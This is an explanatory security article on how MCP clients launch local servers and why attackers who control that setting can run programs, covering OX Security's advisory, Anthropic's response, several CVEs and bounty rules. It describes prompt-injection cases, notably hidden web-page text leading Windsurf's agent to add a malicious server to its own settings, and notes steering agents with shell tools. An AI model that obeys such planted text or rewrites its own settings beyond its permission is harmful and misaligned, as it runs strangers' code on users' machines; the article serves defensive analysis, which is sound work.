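An attacker may be able to run a program through MCP even if every tool handler is safe. A host application starts a local MCP server by launching whatever program is listed in its settings, so anyone who can change those settings can choose what runs. OX Security, which sells software-security products, argued in April 2026 that this is a flaw in MCP itself. Anthropic replied that the behaviour is intended.

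### How a client starts a local server

Suppose the tool that searches the user's notes belongs to a local server written in Python. Its entry in the host's settings might look like this:

```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "notes": {
      "command": "python",
      "args": ["notes_server.py"]
    }
  }
}
```

`command` names the program to start, and `args` lists the arguments to give it. The client then does the following:

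1. It reads the entry.
2. It asks the operating system to start the program with those arguments. The program normally gets the same permissions as the host application.
3. It sends the program its first MCP message and waits for a reply.

Step 2 works even if the program isn't an MCP server. If the entry named a program that deletes files, the client would get no useful reply at step 3, but the files would already be gone.

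The specification doesn't restrict which program a client may launch. Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026), the page on local servers, also states that clients "SHOULD" restart a server that exits unexpectedly, so a client might run a harmful program more than once.

The source code in Model Context Protocol's *stdio*, part of the official Python SDK (software development kit), also starts the process before setting up the exchange of messages. By default, the new process inherits only a few environment variables, which are settings that often hold secret keys. This keeps some keys from a malicious program, but the program can still read the user's files.

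Accounts of the problem differ on whether a shell is involved. The news article *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* says that stdio, the connection method for local servers, executes any operating system command it receives. OX calls the problem command injection, which usually involves a shell. But the Python SDK keeps the program's name separate from its arguments, and a test in the official TypeScript SDK, copied on the MCP directory Glama, checks that the client starts servers with the shell turned off. The security company Cantina more accurately calls stdio "a local process-launch mechanism".

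Leaving out the shell helps if an attacker controls only one argument, but not if they control the whole entry, because they can name a shell as the program.

### OX Security's findings

OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* describes four ways for an attacker to choose the command:

| Route | What the attacker does | Products |
|---|---|---|
| Settings page | Enters a command in a web application's MCP settings, in some cases without logging in | Bisheng (CVE-2026-33224), LiteLLM (CVE-2026-30623), Agent Zero (CVE-2026-30624), GPT Researcher (CVE-2025-65720), Fay (CVE-2026-30618), Jaaz (CVE-2026-30616), Langchain-Chatchat (CVE-2026-30617), LangBot (CVE-2026-54449), LangFlow (no CVE) |
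| Permitted program | Names a program on the application's approved list and uses its options to run something else | Upsonic (CVE-2026-30625), Flowise (CVE-2026-40933) |
| Prompt injection | Hides instructions that lead a coding agent to change its own MCP settings | Windsurf (CVE-2026-30615) |
| Hidden option | Alters a web request to ask for a local server when the settings page offers only remote ones | DocsGPT (CVE-2026-26015), Letta (no CVE) |

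Running an application on one's own computer doesn't always protect it from remote attackers. For example, if someone running GPT Researcher locally opens an attacker's web page, the page can send MCP settings to GPT Researcher, which then runs the attacker's command.

OX Security also reports running commands on six live platforms. The fourth route in its summary, *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*, differs from the others because it uses malicious servers in MCP marketplaces. Nine of the 11 marketplaces OX tried accepted its test server. That is a serious weakness, but safer handling of settings wouldn't fix it, because a user who installs a malicious server is choosing to run the attacker's program.

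### The download and server figures

OX's summary puts the scale of the problem at over 150 million downloads, over 7,000 publicly accessible servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances, but doesn't explain how OX calculated these figures. According to *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*, OX's researchers found the 7,000 servers by scanning and extrapolated to get the 200,000 figure. Penligent's *MCP STDIO RCE, The Agent Execution Boundary Failed* warns that OX hasn't shown that 200,000 servers are open to attack from the internet.

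Even the 7,000 figure is hard to interpret. Nobody can contact a stdio server directly over a network, so the 7,000 are presumably web applications that can launch one. An attacker would still need access to an application's MCP settings, and some applications may let only administrators change those.

The download figure is an even weaker measure of how many people are at risk. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that monthly downloads of MCP's SDKs had quadrupled since the start of the year, which suggests about 100 million a month in January. If OX counted the same software, 150 million would be about six weeks of downloads at January's rate. Automated systems also download the same package repeatedly, and many applications that use an SDK never let a stranger choose what the SDK launches.

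### Anthropic's reply

According to OX, Anthropic declined to change the protocol and called the behaviour "expected". Anthropic also told OX that the way stdio runs programs is a secure default and that developers are responsible for checking what they pass to it.

OX reported these statements while arguing the other side. The closest first-hand statement is the *Security Policy* of the Model Context Protocol project, which Anthropic donated to the Linux Foundation in December 2025. The maintainers write that a malicious local server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run", and that the SDK's stdio transport "is not a sandbox". Anyone who wants to run a local server with fewer permissions has to enforce those limits separately.

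This explains why the SDK doesn't protect users from servers they chose to run, but it doesn't settle OX's main complaint, which is about strangers choosing the server.

The best argument for Anthropic's position is that the feature exists to start programs. Developers write their own servers in many languages, and the SDK can't distinguish a useful program from a harmful one by its name. The application can determine whether the name came from the computer's owner or from a stranger on a website, but the SDK can't. Similarly, when LangChain's calculator passed untrusted code to Python's `exec`, the resulting CVE was for LangChain, not Python.

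Other developers gave OX similar answers. Some said their products were meant to let users run code, and others said responsibility lay with whoever built on their software. A third group pointed out that the code ran in a sandbox. OX agreed that a sandbox can protect other users' data, but replied that an attacker could still use the machine to mine cryptocurrency or relay traffic.

OX proposed that the SDKs either launch only approved commands or use "manifest-only execution", which presumably means launching only servers described in a trusted file. OX's own findings are a good argument against relying on approved commands. Flowise and Upsonic each had a list of approved commands, but the lists included `npx`, a program for running JavaScript packages, and OX used `npx`'s options to run other commands. Removing `npx` would have stopped many ordinary MCP servers from starting. A trusted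 file could work better if an attacker can't edit it.

An SDK could also leave launching programs to the application. The MCP client for the programming language Dart used to take a program's name and arguments. Dart's *update MCPClient.connectStdioServer to operate on streams and sinks (#204)* changed the client to accept a connection to a program that the application has already started. The developers did this for flexibility and to make the client work on the web, not for security. The change makes the launch easier to see in the application's code, but a developer's application could still start whatever program a stranger named.

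OX's stronger argument is that developers make this mistake often. Besides its own findings, it lists five related flaws that others reported in 2025 and 2026, including ones in LibreChat and Cursor. If so many teams misuse a function, its designers should consider making it harder to misuse, even if each team is responsible for its own code.

MCP's history may explain some of these mistakes. The Agentic AI Foundation, the Linux Foundation body that now hosts MCP, writes that the protocol was originally designed for one AI application connecting to a local server. There, the person who edits the settings usually owns the computer. Developers then added the same feature to websites, where the person editing the settings often doesn't own the computer.

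### A user who edits their own settings

Anthropic's position is right when a user adds a server to the settings on their own computer. The user could already run the same program from a terminal, so MCP gives them no new power. Blocking unfamiliar programs would mostly hinder people who write their own servers.

The case is less clear when the user didn't write the entry. Some applications let people install a server by clicking a link, and the link can contain a command that the user never sees. Nine months before OX published its findings, *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025) proposed requiring the client to show the full command with its arguments, warn that it could be dangerous, and wait for the user to approve it.

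That proposal is now final. It gives users the information they need to choose, though Delimarsky acknowledges that some will still approve a malicious command. A client that also runs new servers in a sandbox would protect more people.

### Bisheng and settings supplied by strangers

Bisheng is an open-source platform for building AI applications, and a company can run it as a website with many users. OX describes an attack with these steps:

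1. The attacker creates an account, which anyone can do because registration is open.
2. The attacker opens the page for adding an MCP server and submits an entry for a local one, naming a program and its arguments.
3. Bisheng passes both to the MCP SDK without checking them against a list of permitted programs.
4. The SDK starts the program on the company's server, with Bisheng's permissions.

"Local" here means on the company's server, not on the attacker's computer, so the attack is remote code execution even though the SDK worked as designed.

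The fix belongs mainly in Bisheng. Only Bisheng can identify the entry as coming from someone who had just registered, and it could reject local servers submitted by ordinary users. It could also let users choose from a few servers set up by an administrator, as OX recommends. The check has to happen on Bisheng's own server, because an attacker can bypass a settings page that only hides the option, as OX did with DocsGPT.

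OX's summary marks Bisheng as patched, but its advisory still lists all versions as affected, with a note that OX will update the entry. OX is the main source for how the flaw works. Vulners' *CVE-2026-33224* (2026), an entry in a vulnerability search service, bases its description on press coverage.

LangBot, a platform for chatbots in messaging apps, has a better-documented flaw of the same kind. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-54449 Detail*, any logged-in user could add or change a local server "without an adequate authorization boundary". This description places the error in LangBot's permissions, which supports Anthropic's view of who should fix such flaws. OSV's *CVE-2026-54449* (2026) gives the flaw a severity score of 8.8, which is high but just below the threshold for OX's rating of "critical".

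### Windsurf and settings changed by an agent

Windsurf is a code editor with a built-in agent. NVD's *CVE-2026-30615 Detail* describes how a web page could make version 1.9544.26 run an attacker's commands. When Windsurf processes the page, hidden instructions in it cause the agent to add a malicious local server to the user's MCP settings. Windsurf then starts that server without asking the user.

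This case is harder for Anthropic's position than the first one, because an attacker decided what went into the user's settings. But applications must control who changes their settings, and Windsurf let text from a web page change them, so by that principle Windsurf clearly needed a fix. A different launch function in the SDK might have helped, but the agent could still have rewritten its own settings.

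INCIBE's *CVE-2026-30615* (2026) classifies the flaw as command injection and scores it 8.0. OX rates it critical and in April listed it as reported, not patched.

OX found similar behaviour in Cursor, Claude Code, Gemini-CLI and GitHub Copilot, but those products required at least one action by the user before the settings changed. Their developers therefore didn't consider the behaviour a vulnerability. OX objects that a user may approve the change without knowing what it does.

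An approval request gives the user a chance to stop the attack, but how much it helps depends on what it shows. The risk is clearer to a user who is asked "Allow this new program to run every time you open the editor?" than to one who is asked "Allow the agent to edit this file?", which sounds routine. OX Security notes that Copilot showed an explicit warning.

MCP's consent rule may not cover this route. The rule applies to clients that offer one-click installation, but Windsurf's agent changed the settings itself. A safer client would ask for approval whenever a new launch command appeared, no matter who or what added it. It could also follow NVIDIA's advice and prevent the agent from editing the settings.

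### OpenCode and a hostile remote server

In October 2026, researchers at Pillar Security publicised a flaw in OpenCode, a coding agent that can connect to MCP servers. The Hacker News' *OpenCode Flaw Lets Malicious MCP Servers Execute Code During Sign-In* (2026) reports that a malicious server could run code on the user's computer when the user began signing in. The flaw affected Windows and WSL, a system for running Linux programs inside Windows.

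When a user signs in to a remote MCP server, the server tells the client which web address to open. *The annoying part is not the bug* (claudenews, 2026) explains that OpenCode passed this address to a shell, so a specially written address could run a command. The commentary also mentions a nearly identical flaw the year before in mcp-remote, another MCP program.

OpenCode's flaw is ordinary command injection, not part of MCP's intended behavior. The user agreed to open a login page, not to run a program. The argument that a malicious server already has code execution doesn't apply, because a remote server runs on someone else's machine. The MCP project's policy makes the same distinction, generally excluding attacks between a client and a local server but still accepting reports about SDK code that an attacker can reach through a remote connection.

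Model Context Protocol's security guide now says that clients "MUST NOT" use a shell to open these addresses and must reject any that aren't ordinary web addresses. Avoiding the shell would have prevented OpenCode's flaw.

OpenCode's developers fixed the flaw, but Pillar Security complained that they did so silently, leaving users unaware of the risk (Poireault, 2026, *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw*). According to claudenews, the flaw received no CVE number, and the developers considered malicious servers outside the product's threat model (the attacks it is meant to resist). That seems hard to justify for a product that invites users to connect to other people's servers.

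### What MCP has changed since April 2026

A new version of the MCP specification came out in July 2026, three months after OX's report. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists many changes, including stricter sign-in checks, but none that affects how a client launches a local server. The Python SDK's code from September still accepts any program name.

The security guide goes further than the specification. Besides the consent rule, it recommends that clients highlight suspicious commands and run local servers in a sandbox with few permissions. The sandbox would limit the damage in the Windsurf case even if the agent changed the settings. But sandboxing is only a recommendation, so a client can follow the guide's binding rules and still give every local server full access to the user's files.

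The guide also describes stdio as "not inherently vulnerable", but warns about setups where a separate program, called a proxy, launches servers for a web-based client. An attacker who can run code in the client's web page may be able to steal the token the client uses to log in to the proxy, then have the proxy launch any program. The guide recommends that such proxies isolate the programs they start and require extra authorisation for dangerous commands.

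More changes may follow. MCP now has a Security Interest Group. According to Model Context Protocol, its responsibilities include isolating local servers and helping clients verify the programs they launch. Verification could help users avoid altered or counterfeit servers, but it wouldn't have protected Bisheng if the attacker had named a genuine program already on the machine, such as a shell.

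## How a case is classed: remote code execution, server-side request forgery or intended behaviour

When a stranger on Bisheng's website and a programmer on their own laptop each add a local MCP server, the same function in the SDK starts whatever program they name. The stranger's case is remote code execution and the programmer's is ordinary use. Knowing what ran is therefore not enough to classify a case. Four questions usually are:

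1. Who supplied the input? The answer should be a person, not the model. If the model wrote a command because of a line in a stranger's note, the stranger supplied it. NVIDIA reasons the same way about model-written code: if the model was following untrusted input, the code is untrusted too.
2. Which sink did the input reach? It might be a shell, a function that runs code or a function that fetches a web address.
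3. Was that person meant to have that power? The product's documentation, its login rules and whatever the user approved all help to answer this.
4. On whose machine did it take effect? A container counts as a machine here, so it also matters whose data and passwords are inside it.

A case is remote code execution (RCE) if an outsider's code ran on a machine where the outsider had no right to run it. It is server-side request forgery (SSRF) if the outsider instead chose where a server sent a request. It is intended behaviour if the person was meant to have the power they used, however dangerous the command was.

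Suppose the agent that searches a user's notes uses `run_command` to delete a folder. If the user asked for the deletion, this is intended behaviour. If the instruction came from a stranger's note, it is RCE. If the model misunderstood the user, none of the three labels fits, because there was no attacker. OWASP would count that mistake as Excessive Agency.

Most disputes are about whether the behaviour was intended. A vendor can truthfully reply that a shell tool is meant to run commands, but only the user has permission to run them, not a stranger who wrote text that the model read. Approval complicates this, because a user can grant the stranger that permission by clicking a button. It seems fair to count the approval only if the request showed what would happen.

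### Prompt injection, command injection and code execution

Several names can be correct for one incident, because they can describe its cause, the weakness it exploited or its consequence. In the attack on git-mcp-server, the cause was prompt injection, in which instructions in a commit message steered the model. The weakness was command injection, because the handler pasted the model's text into a shell command. The consequence was code execution, because the attacker's command then ran on the programmer's computer.

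CWE catalogues weaknesses, so it has no entry for RCE. SSRF causes more confusion because people use the same name for the weakness and for what the attacker gains. These are the entries that matter most for agents:

| Sink | What goes wrong | Entry | Usual consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A command for any kind of interpreter | Outside text changes the command | CWE-77 | Depends on the interpreter |
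| An operating-system shell | Outside text changes the command or adds another | CWE-78 | Code execution |
| A program started with a list of arguments | The program reads outside text as an option | CWE-88 | Anything from a leaked file list to code execution |
| A function that runs text as code, such as `eval` | Outside text becomes part of the code | CWE-94 | Code execution inside the application |
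| A function that fetches a web address | Outside text chooses the destination | CWE-918 | SSRF |

CWE-77 is the general entry for command injection, and CWE-78 is its operating-system version. In their scan of MCP servers, Sun and colleagues matched functions that start processes to CWE-78 and functions that send web requests to CWE-918.

A hijacked free-form shell doesn't fit this table well. *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (stack.watch, 2025) quotes a definition of CWE-77, which applies when outside input contains special elements that could modify "the intended command". *CVE-2026-10561* (Securitricks) defines CWE-94 almost identically, with code in place of a command. The handler of `search_folder` has an intended search command, which a semicolon can change. `run_command` has no intended command for an attacker to modify, because the model writes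 the whole line.

Hijacking `run_command` clearly leads to code execution, but the weakness has no obvious catalogue entry. Sun and colleagues leave such tools out of their counts for roughly this reason. LLMMathChain is easier to classify because it was meant only for calculations but ran any Python it received.

### Does free-form mean RCE and preset mean SSRF?

The type of tool determines the class only in the simplest cases, where free-form command tools are RCE risks and preset tools are SSRF risks at most. A stranger who steers an agent with an unrestricted shell can run code, but if the agent's only tool is `fetch_page`, the stranger can directly do no more than choose where the server sends requests.

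The shortcut fails badly for preset tools in general. About half of the CVEs that Sun and colleagues obtained were for command injection, even though they excluded tools designed to run commands. Many of the others were for path traversal, which fits neither label. Using the shortcut to decide which of these servers needed a sandbox would have given the wrong answer for about half of them.

Langflow, an open-source tool for building AI agents and workflows, had a preset operation that was supposed to check whether Python code was valid without running it. IBM, which handles Langflow's vulnerability reports, explains that the operation executed parts of the code while checking it, including default arguments and decorators (lines that modify a function). Someone could therefore run commands by submitting code to be checked.

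Preset tools can also lead to code execution even when no handler is faulty, as with the agent that is allowed to edit files and run tests. An SSRF flaw can also lead to code execution if the request reaches a build server that accepts jobs from inside the network.

Not every case involving a free-form command tool is remote code execution. A user who runs their own commands is using the tool as intended, not attacking anyone. If the shell is in an empty container that can still reach the company's network, the most useful thing an attacker can do may be to send requests to internal systems. The attacker has then run code, but the damage resembles that of server-side request forgery.

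Classifying a case by its sink is more reliable than classifying it by the format of the tool call, which mainly affects how easy the sink is to find. The sink is obvious from the description of `run_command`, but for a preset tool, somebody has to read the handler to find it.

### Four cases

| Case | Who supplied the input | Sink and weakness | Meant to have that power? | Where it took effect | Class |
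|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A note hijacks an agent that has `run_command` | A stranger | Shell, with no faulty handler | No | The user's computer | RCE through prompt injection |
| A note makes an agent put shell punctuation in a preset tool's argument | A stranger | Shell, CWE-78 | No | The user's computer | RCE through prompt injection and command injection |
| A support ticket makes `fetch_page` open an internal page | A stranger | Address fetch, CWE-918 | No | The company's network | SSRF |
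| An agent runs a command in a disposable sandbox | The user | Shell, with no faulty handler | Yes | A temporary container | Intended behaviour |

A hijacked shell counts as remote code execution (RCE) even if the tool worked as designed, because a stranger ran commands on the user's computer. A maintainer might object to the label, but that objection is about who should fix the problem. If the product promised an approval step or a sandbox and the attack got past it, the product has a flaw. If the user switched off every safeguard and then had the agent read a stranger's email, there may be nothing in the product to patch.

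A command run in a disposable sandbox is harder to classify if it came from a stranger's document. This still meets the literal definition of RCE, because an outsider's code ran on someone else's machine. But if the container holds nothing private, has no network access and is deleted after the task, the attacker can do little except waste processor time or falsify the agent's answer. Calling this RCE without mentioning the container would mislead most readers.

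Sun and colleagues call the bytebot flaw remote code execution even though the attacker's commands run inside a container. That seems right, because the container holds the agent's desktop, so an attacker can reach whatever the user has put there. If the code escapes the container, the case is also remote code execution on the host machine.

### Flaws that need a language model

Ma and colleagues built their dataset, LiLCVE, around a distinction between two kinds of flaw in AI software. An *LLM-in-the-loop vulnerability* is one that an attacker can exploit only through something a language model does. An *LLM-ecosystem vulnerability* is in software that uses a language model, but the attacker doesn't need the model to exploit it. For example, a program might load a model file in a way that runs code hidden in the file before the model has produced any output.

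Five security researchers independently labelled each of the 2,888 vulnerabilities, then settled disagreements by discussion. They classed 41 as "in the loop", meaning the flaw needs a language model, and 75 as "in the ecosystem". They set aside the other 2,772 as unrelated to language models. The boundary between the last two groups is a little unclear, because all 2,888 came from AI components. But this doesn't affect the flaws that need a model, which make up only 1.4 percent of the total. Ma and colleagues cite an older dataset in which the share was even lower, at 11 of 1,229.

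They sort the 41 by what the application does with the model's output:

| Category | Flaws | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Runs generated code or expressions | 20 | LangChain's LLMMathChain (CVE-2023-29374) |
| Runs generated database queries | 7 | LlamaIndex (CVE-2024-12911) |
| Lets the model choose a tool or its arguments | 7 | Markdownify (CVE-2025-5273) |
| Displays the output unsafely | 4 | ChuanhuChatGPT, a chat interface (CVE-2024-3402) |
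| Parses the output or passes it to other functions | 3 | vLLM, software for running models (CVE-2025-9141) |

Four CWE injection categories account for 65.9 percent of the 41 flaws: code injection (CWE-94), SQL injection (CWE-89), command injection (CWE-77) and the general injection category (CWE-74). The ecosystem flaws look more like those in other software, with many cases of path traversal, SSRF and cross-site scripting.

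Of the 41 in-the-loop flaws, 21 (51.2 percent) are critical, but with so few cases the margin of error is about plus or minus 15 percentage points. Ma and colleagues conclude that these flaws are more severe than others, but they report the size of the difference inconsistently. Their abstract gives 15.5 percent more critical flaws than in the ecosystem group and 30.3 percent more than in conventional software, while their main text gives 28.8 and 35.1 percent for the same comparisons.

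These flaws may be severe because nearly half of them involve running code, not because they involve a model. Flaws that let an attacker run code tend to get high severity scores in any software. A fairer test would compare the scores for code injection through a model with those for code injection without one.

Whether an attacker needs the model to exploit a flaw can also depend on how someone installs the software. If Markdownify runs locally, an outsider has to get a model to call its tools. The outsider could call them directly if somebody put the same server, with the same mistake in its handler, on the open internet without a login.

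### Langflow and CVE-2026-110186

In October 2026, IBM disclosed a flaw in Langflow that it described as "unauthenticated remote code execution exploitable through model context protocol tool enumeration", according to The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026). "Tool enumeration" means asking an MCP server for its list of tools, though IBM's description sounds as if the flaw should involve a model. The flaw, CVE-2026-110186, has a severity score of 9.8, and the attacker doesn't need an account.

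Trent (2026), in *MCP as the New Attack Surface*, reconstructs the attack:

1. The attacker asks Langflow to log them in. Langflow's automatic login gives them a session with full administrator rights. This is a separate flaw, CVE-2026-93680, which Trent lists as improper authentication (CWE-287).
2. The attacker uses the session to reach Langflow's MCP server and list its tools.
3. They create or change a workflow so that it includes a component written in Python.
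4. Langflow runs the component on its server (CWE-94).

No language model reads or writes anything in these four steps. The attacker uses MCP only to reach Langflow's functions, so this is an ecosystem flaw by Ma and colleagues' definitions. It is also clearly RCE. Langflow intentionally lets people write Python components, but it shouldn't let strangers do so on a company's server.

Parts of Trent's account go beyond the public evidence. An attack module in Metasploit, a widely used testing toolkit, covers only the login flaw. It connects without a password and lists the tools, but doesn't run any code. The Hacker News reports that IBM's bulletin doesn't specify whether servers with automatic login turned off are vulnerable.

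IBM's bulletin also includes CVE-2026-110193, which lets someone with a low-privileged account make Langflow's built-in assistant "generate or submit" component code that runs operating-system commands. If the assistant generates the code, the attacker is exploiting the model's behaviour. IBM's *Langflow OSS is affected by arbitrary code execution* describes an earlier case, CVE-2026-9196, where weak checks applied both to components the assistant had generated and to those that users supplied, so an attacker may not have needed the model to exploit the weakness.

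The repairs differ by the type of case. Training a model to refuse harmful requests would not help with CVE-2026-110186, but requiring a proper login should block the route that Trent describes. In CVE-2026-110193, the attacker already has a login, so Langflow needs to check or isolate the code itself.

Automatic login also shows how "intended behaviour" can change. Langflow's code contained a note that the setting bypassed authentication and was only for development, yet version 1.12.8 still had it on by default. Most people never read such notes, so administrators may not have seen the warning. IBM treated its incomplete repair of automatic login as a vulnerability. Version 1.13.0, which fixes all four flaws in the bulletin, turns the setting off by default.

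### A "remote" flaw with a local score

A flaw can be labelled "remote code execution" even when the attack is scored as local. In August 2025, Microsoft disclosed CVE-2025-53773, a command injection flaw in GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio. Microsoft titled its disclosure *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), but the severity score is for a local attack. MITRE's public CVE record of the same title (2025) also describes an attacker who can "execute code locally".

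Microsoft explains that "Remote" refers to where the attacker is. The attack happens on the victim's machine, after the user triggers it in the application. By the four questions this is still RCE, because an outsider's code runs on someone else's computer.

CVSS records the settings behind a score in a short code called a vector. For this flaw, the attack is local (AV:L), uncomplicated and possible without an account, but a user has to take some action (UI:R). The effects stay within the same security authority, and the harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability is high.

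For flaws that share all of these settings except the route and the user's involvement, the CVSS 3.1 formula reduces to:

score = 5.87 + 5.38 × route × user, rounded up to one decimal place

The route counts as 0.55 if it is local and 0.85 if it is over a network. The user's part counts as 0.62 if the attack needs their help and 0.85 if it doesn't. Three flaws with these settings show the effect:

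| Flaw | Route | User's help | Before rounding | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-53773, Copilot and Visual Studio | Local | Needed | 7.71 | 7.8 |
| CVE-2025-62222, Copilot Chat | Network | Needed | 8.71 | 8.8 |
| CVE-2026-9198, Langflow's code checker | Network | Not needed | 9.76 | 9.8 |

STAR Labs' *Visual Studio Code CoPilot Chat Extension* (2025) details the Copilot Chat flaw, which, like the other Copilot flaw, is command injection in a coding assistant and needs the user's help. The two flaws' scores differ by one point only because one is rated "local" and the other "network". That choice may reflect a real difference in how the attacks arrive, but it can also be a judgement call when an attacker on the internet writes text that an assistant on a laptop then acts on.

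CVSS has no metric for whether an attack involves a language model. If an attacker needs a low-privileged account but no help from a user, the same formula gives 8.8, the score IBM gave CVE-2026-110193. The account requirement is enough to explain why that flaw scores one point lower than CVE-2026-110186.

The scores also don't measure how often an attack on a model succeeds. An injection that works once in 50 attempts could get the same base score as one that works every time.

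### Where bounty programmes disagree

Many companies pay outsiders to report flaws through bug bounty programmes, whose rules determine which reports count. The rules differ on whether to count prompt injection, code that runs in a sandbox and attacks that need the user to do something.

Bugcrowd, which runs bounty programmes for other companies, added language models to its rating system in December 2023. It gave prompt injection, which it defined to include jailbreaks, its top priority, P1. Its *Vulnerability Rating Taxonomy* (2021) had already given RCE the same priority, so making a chatbot misbehave was rated as urgent as taking over a server. Bugcrowd rated Excessive Agency one level lower, at P2, so a report about a hijacked agent could get either rating, depending on whether the researcher emphasised the injection or the agent's unnecessary permissions.

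OpenAI (2026) set narrower rules in March 2026 for a new safety bounty programme. The programme accepts reports of prompt injection if a third party's text can hijack a victim's agent and make it do something harmful or leak sensitive information, and if the attack works at least half the time. Jailbreaks are out of scope. The programme also accepts reports that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities, and OpenAI may move a report between this programme and its existing security programme.

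OpenAI's rules fit agents better than Bugcrowd's 2023 ratings do, because they take into account who is attacking whom. The 50 percent threshold makes reports easier to reproduce, but it is harder to defend as a measure of danger, since an attack that works 20 percent of the time would still hijack about 200 agents if 1,000 of them read the same page. Forever Security's planted file would have easily passed the threshold against Codex, but its file for Claude Code worked about half the time and would have been a borderline case.

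0DIN, a bounty programme for generative AI, has two rules that depend on where code takes effect. Its *Program Scope* covers sandboxed code only if it escapes the sandbox, and lists $2,500 for using a model's ability to run code or call tools to break out. Its rules for agents separately cover cases where an agent runs an attacker's code or commands "on your machine".

GitHub's *Ineligible submissions* includes arbitrary code execution in the jobs that update a project's dependencies, so a researcher who reported it could receive no reward. Some developers gave OX Security a similar answer, pointing out that their products ran code in a sandbox. Sun and colleagues, by contrast, counted the flaw in bytebot's container as RCE. OpenAI's announcement has no rule for sandboxed code or for actions that a user has approved.

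Vendors also differ on whether a flaw counts as a vulnerability if the user has to act first. Microsoft issued a CVE for its Copilot flaw even though a user had to trigger the attack. The makers of several other coding agents told OX that similar behaviour wasn't a vulnerability because the user had to act before the agent's settings changed. These positions may be compatible, since a user who opens a project containing hidden text hasn't agreed to anything, unlike one who approves a change. But the difference is slight if the approval request hides the important part of the change.

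The *Participation Guidelines* of Huntr, which ran a bounty programme for open-source AI software, show how old rules can produce strange results for agents. Huntr usually marked command injection in a locally installed library as informational if nobody could exploit it remotely, unless people commonly used the library in applications open to remote access. A local MCP server accepts no connections from other machines, which suggests that a flaw in one would be informational. But an attacker can reach the server by hiding instructions in a web page, and that attacker is remote as Microsoft uses the word.

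Huntr also treated blind or otherwise limited SSRF as informational. But IBM gave a CVE and a score of 4.3 to an SSRF flaw in Langflow that required an account and exposed little information. Google also gave a CVE to the more serious SSRF flaw in its MCP Toolbox.

The evidence a researcher supplies can also change the outcome. Anthropic reopened Cyata's report on its git server only after Cyata demonstrated code execution, although the weakness had not changed.

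Some of these programmes have since closed or paused. Huntr stopped accepting reports about open-source software on 30 June 2026, partly to spare maintainers the work of sorting them, and now runs hacking contests on systems it controls. It said reports still unprocessed at the end of July would stay private. Garland (2026) reports in *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* that Google has frozen its open-source bounty programme. Technology companies complain that poorly researched AI-generated reports make real flaws harder to find.

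With fewer outside programmes, each project's maintainers will make more of the decisions. Huntr used to be able to overrule a maintainer who didn't want to issue a CVE for a serious flaw. A researcher who disagrees with a maintainer now has one fewer place to appeal.

### What turns on the label

The most immediate effect is on who hears about the problem. Security teams use software that compares their installed programs with public lists of CVEs. OpenCode's sign-in flaw had no CVE number, so a team relying on these lists would have had no warning to update. Langflow's code-checker flaw had one, and in August 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to exploit, so a team with many repairs to make could see that this one was urgent.

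The label also affects which flaws get fixed first. A company that fixes only critical flaws immediately would patch the Langflow flaw, scored 9.8, and leave the Copilot flaw, scored 7.8, for later, although both let an outsider run code. That order may be sensible for a server that anyone on the internet can reach. It is riskier for a software company whose programmers open strangers' projects every day, because the user action that lowers Copilot's score is part of their normal work.

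Researchers have an incentive to label a flaw RCE, the most alarming option, because it gets more attention and often more money. Maintainers have an incentive to call the same flaw "intended behaviour", because that closes the report without any work. A report that gives the cause, the weakness, the consequence and the location separately is harder to inflate or dismiss. For bytebot, it might read: "Prompt injection can exploit command injection (CWE-78) in the file-writing tool, which lets an outsider run commands as root inside the container." A maintainer could argue that the container makes the flaw less urgent, but would still have to fix the handler.
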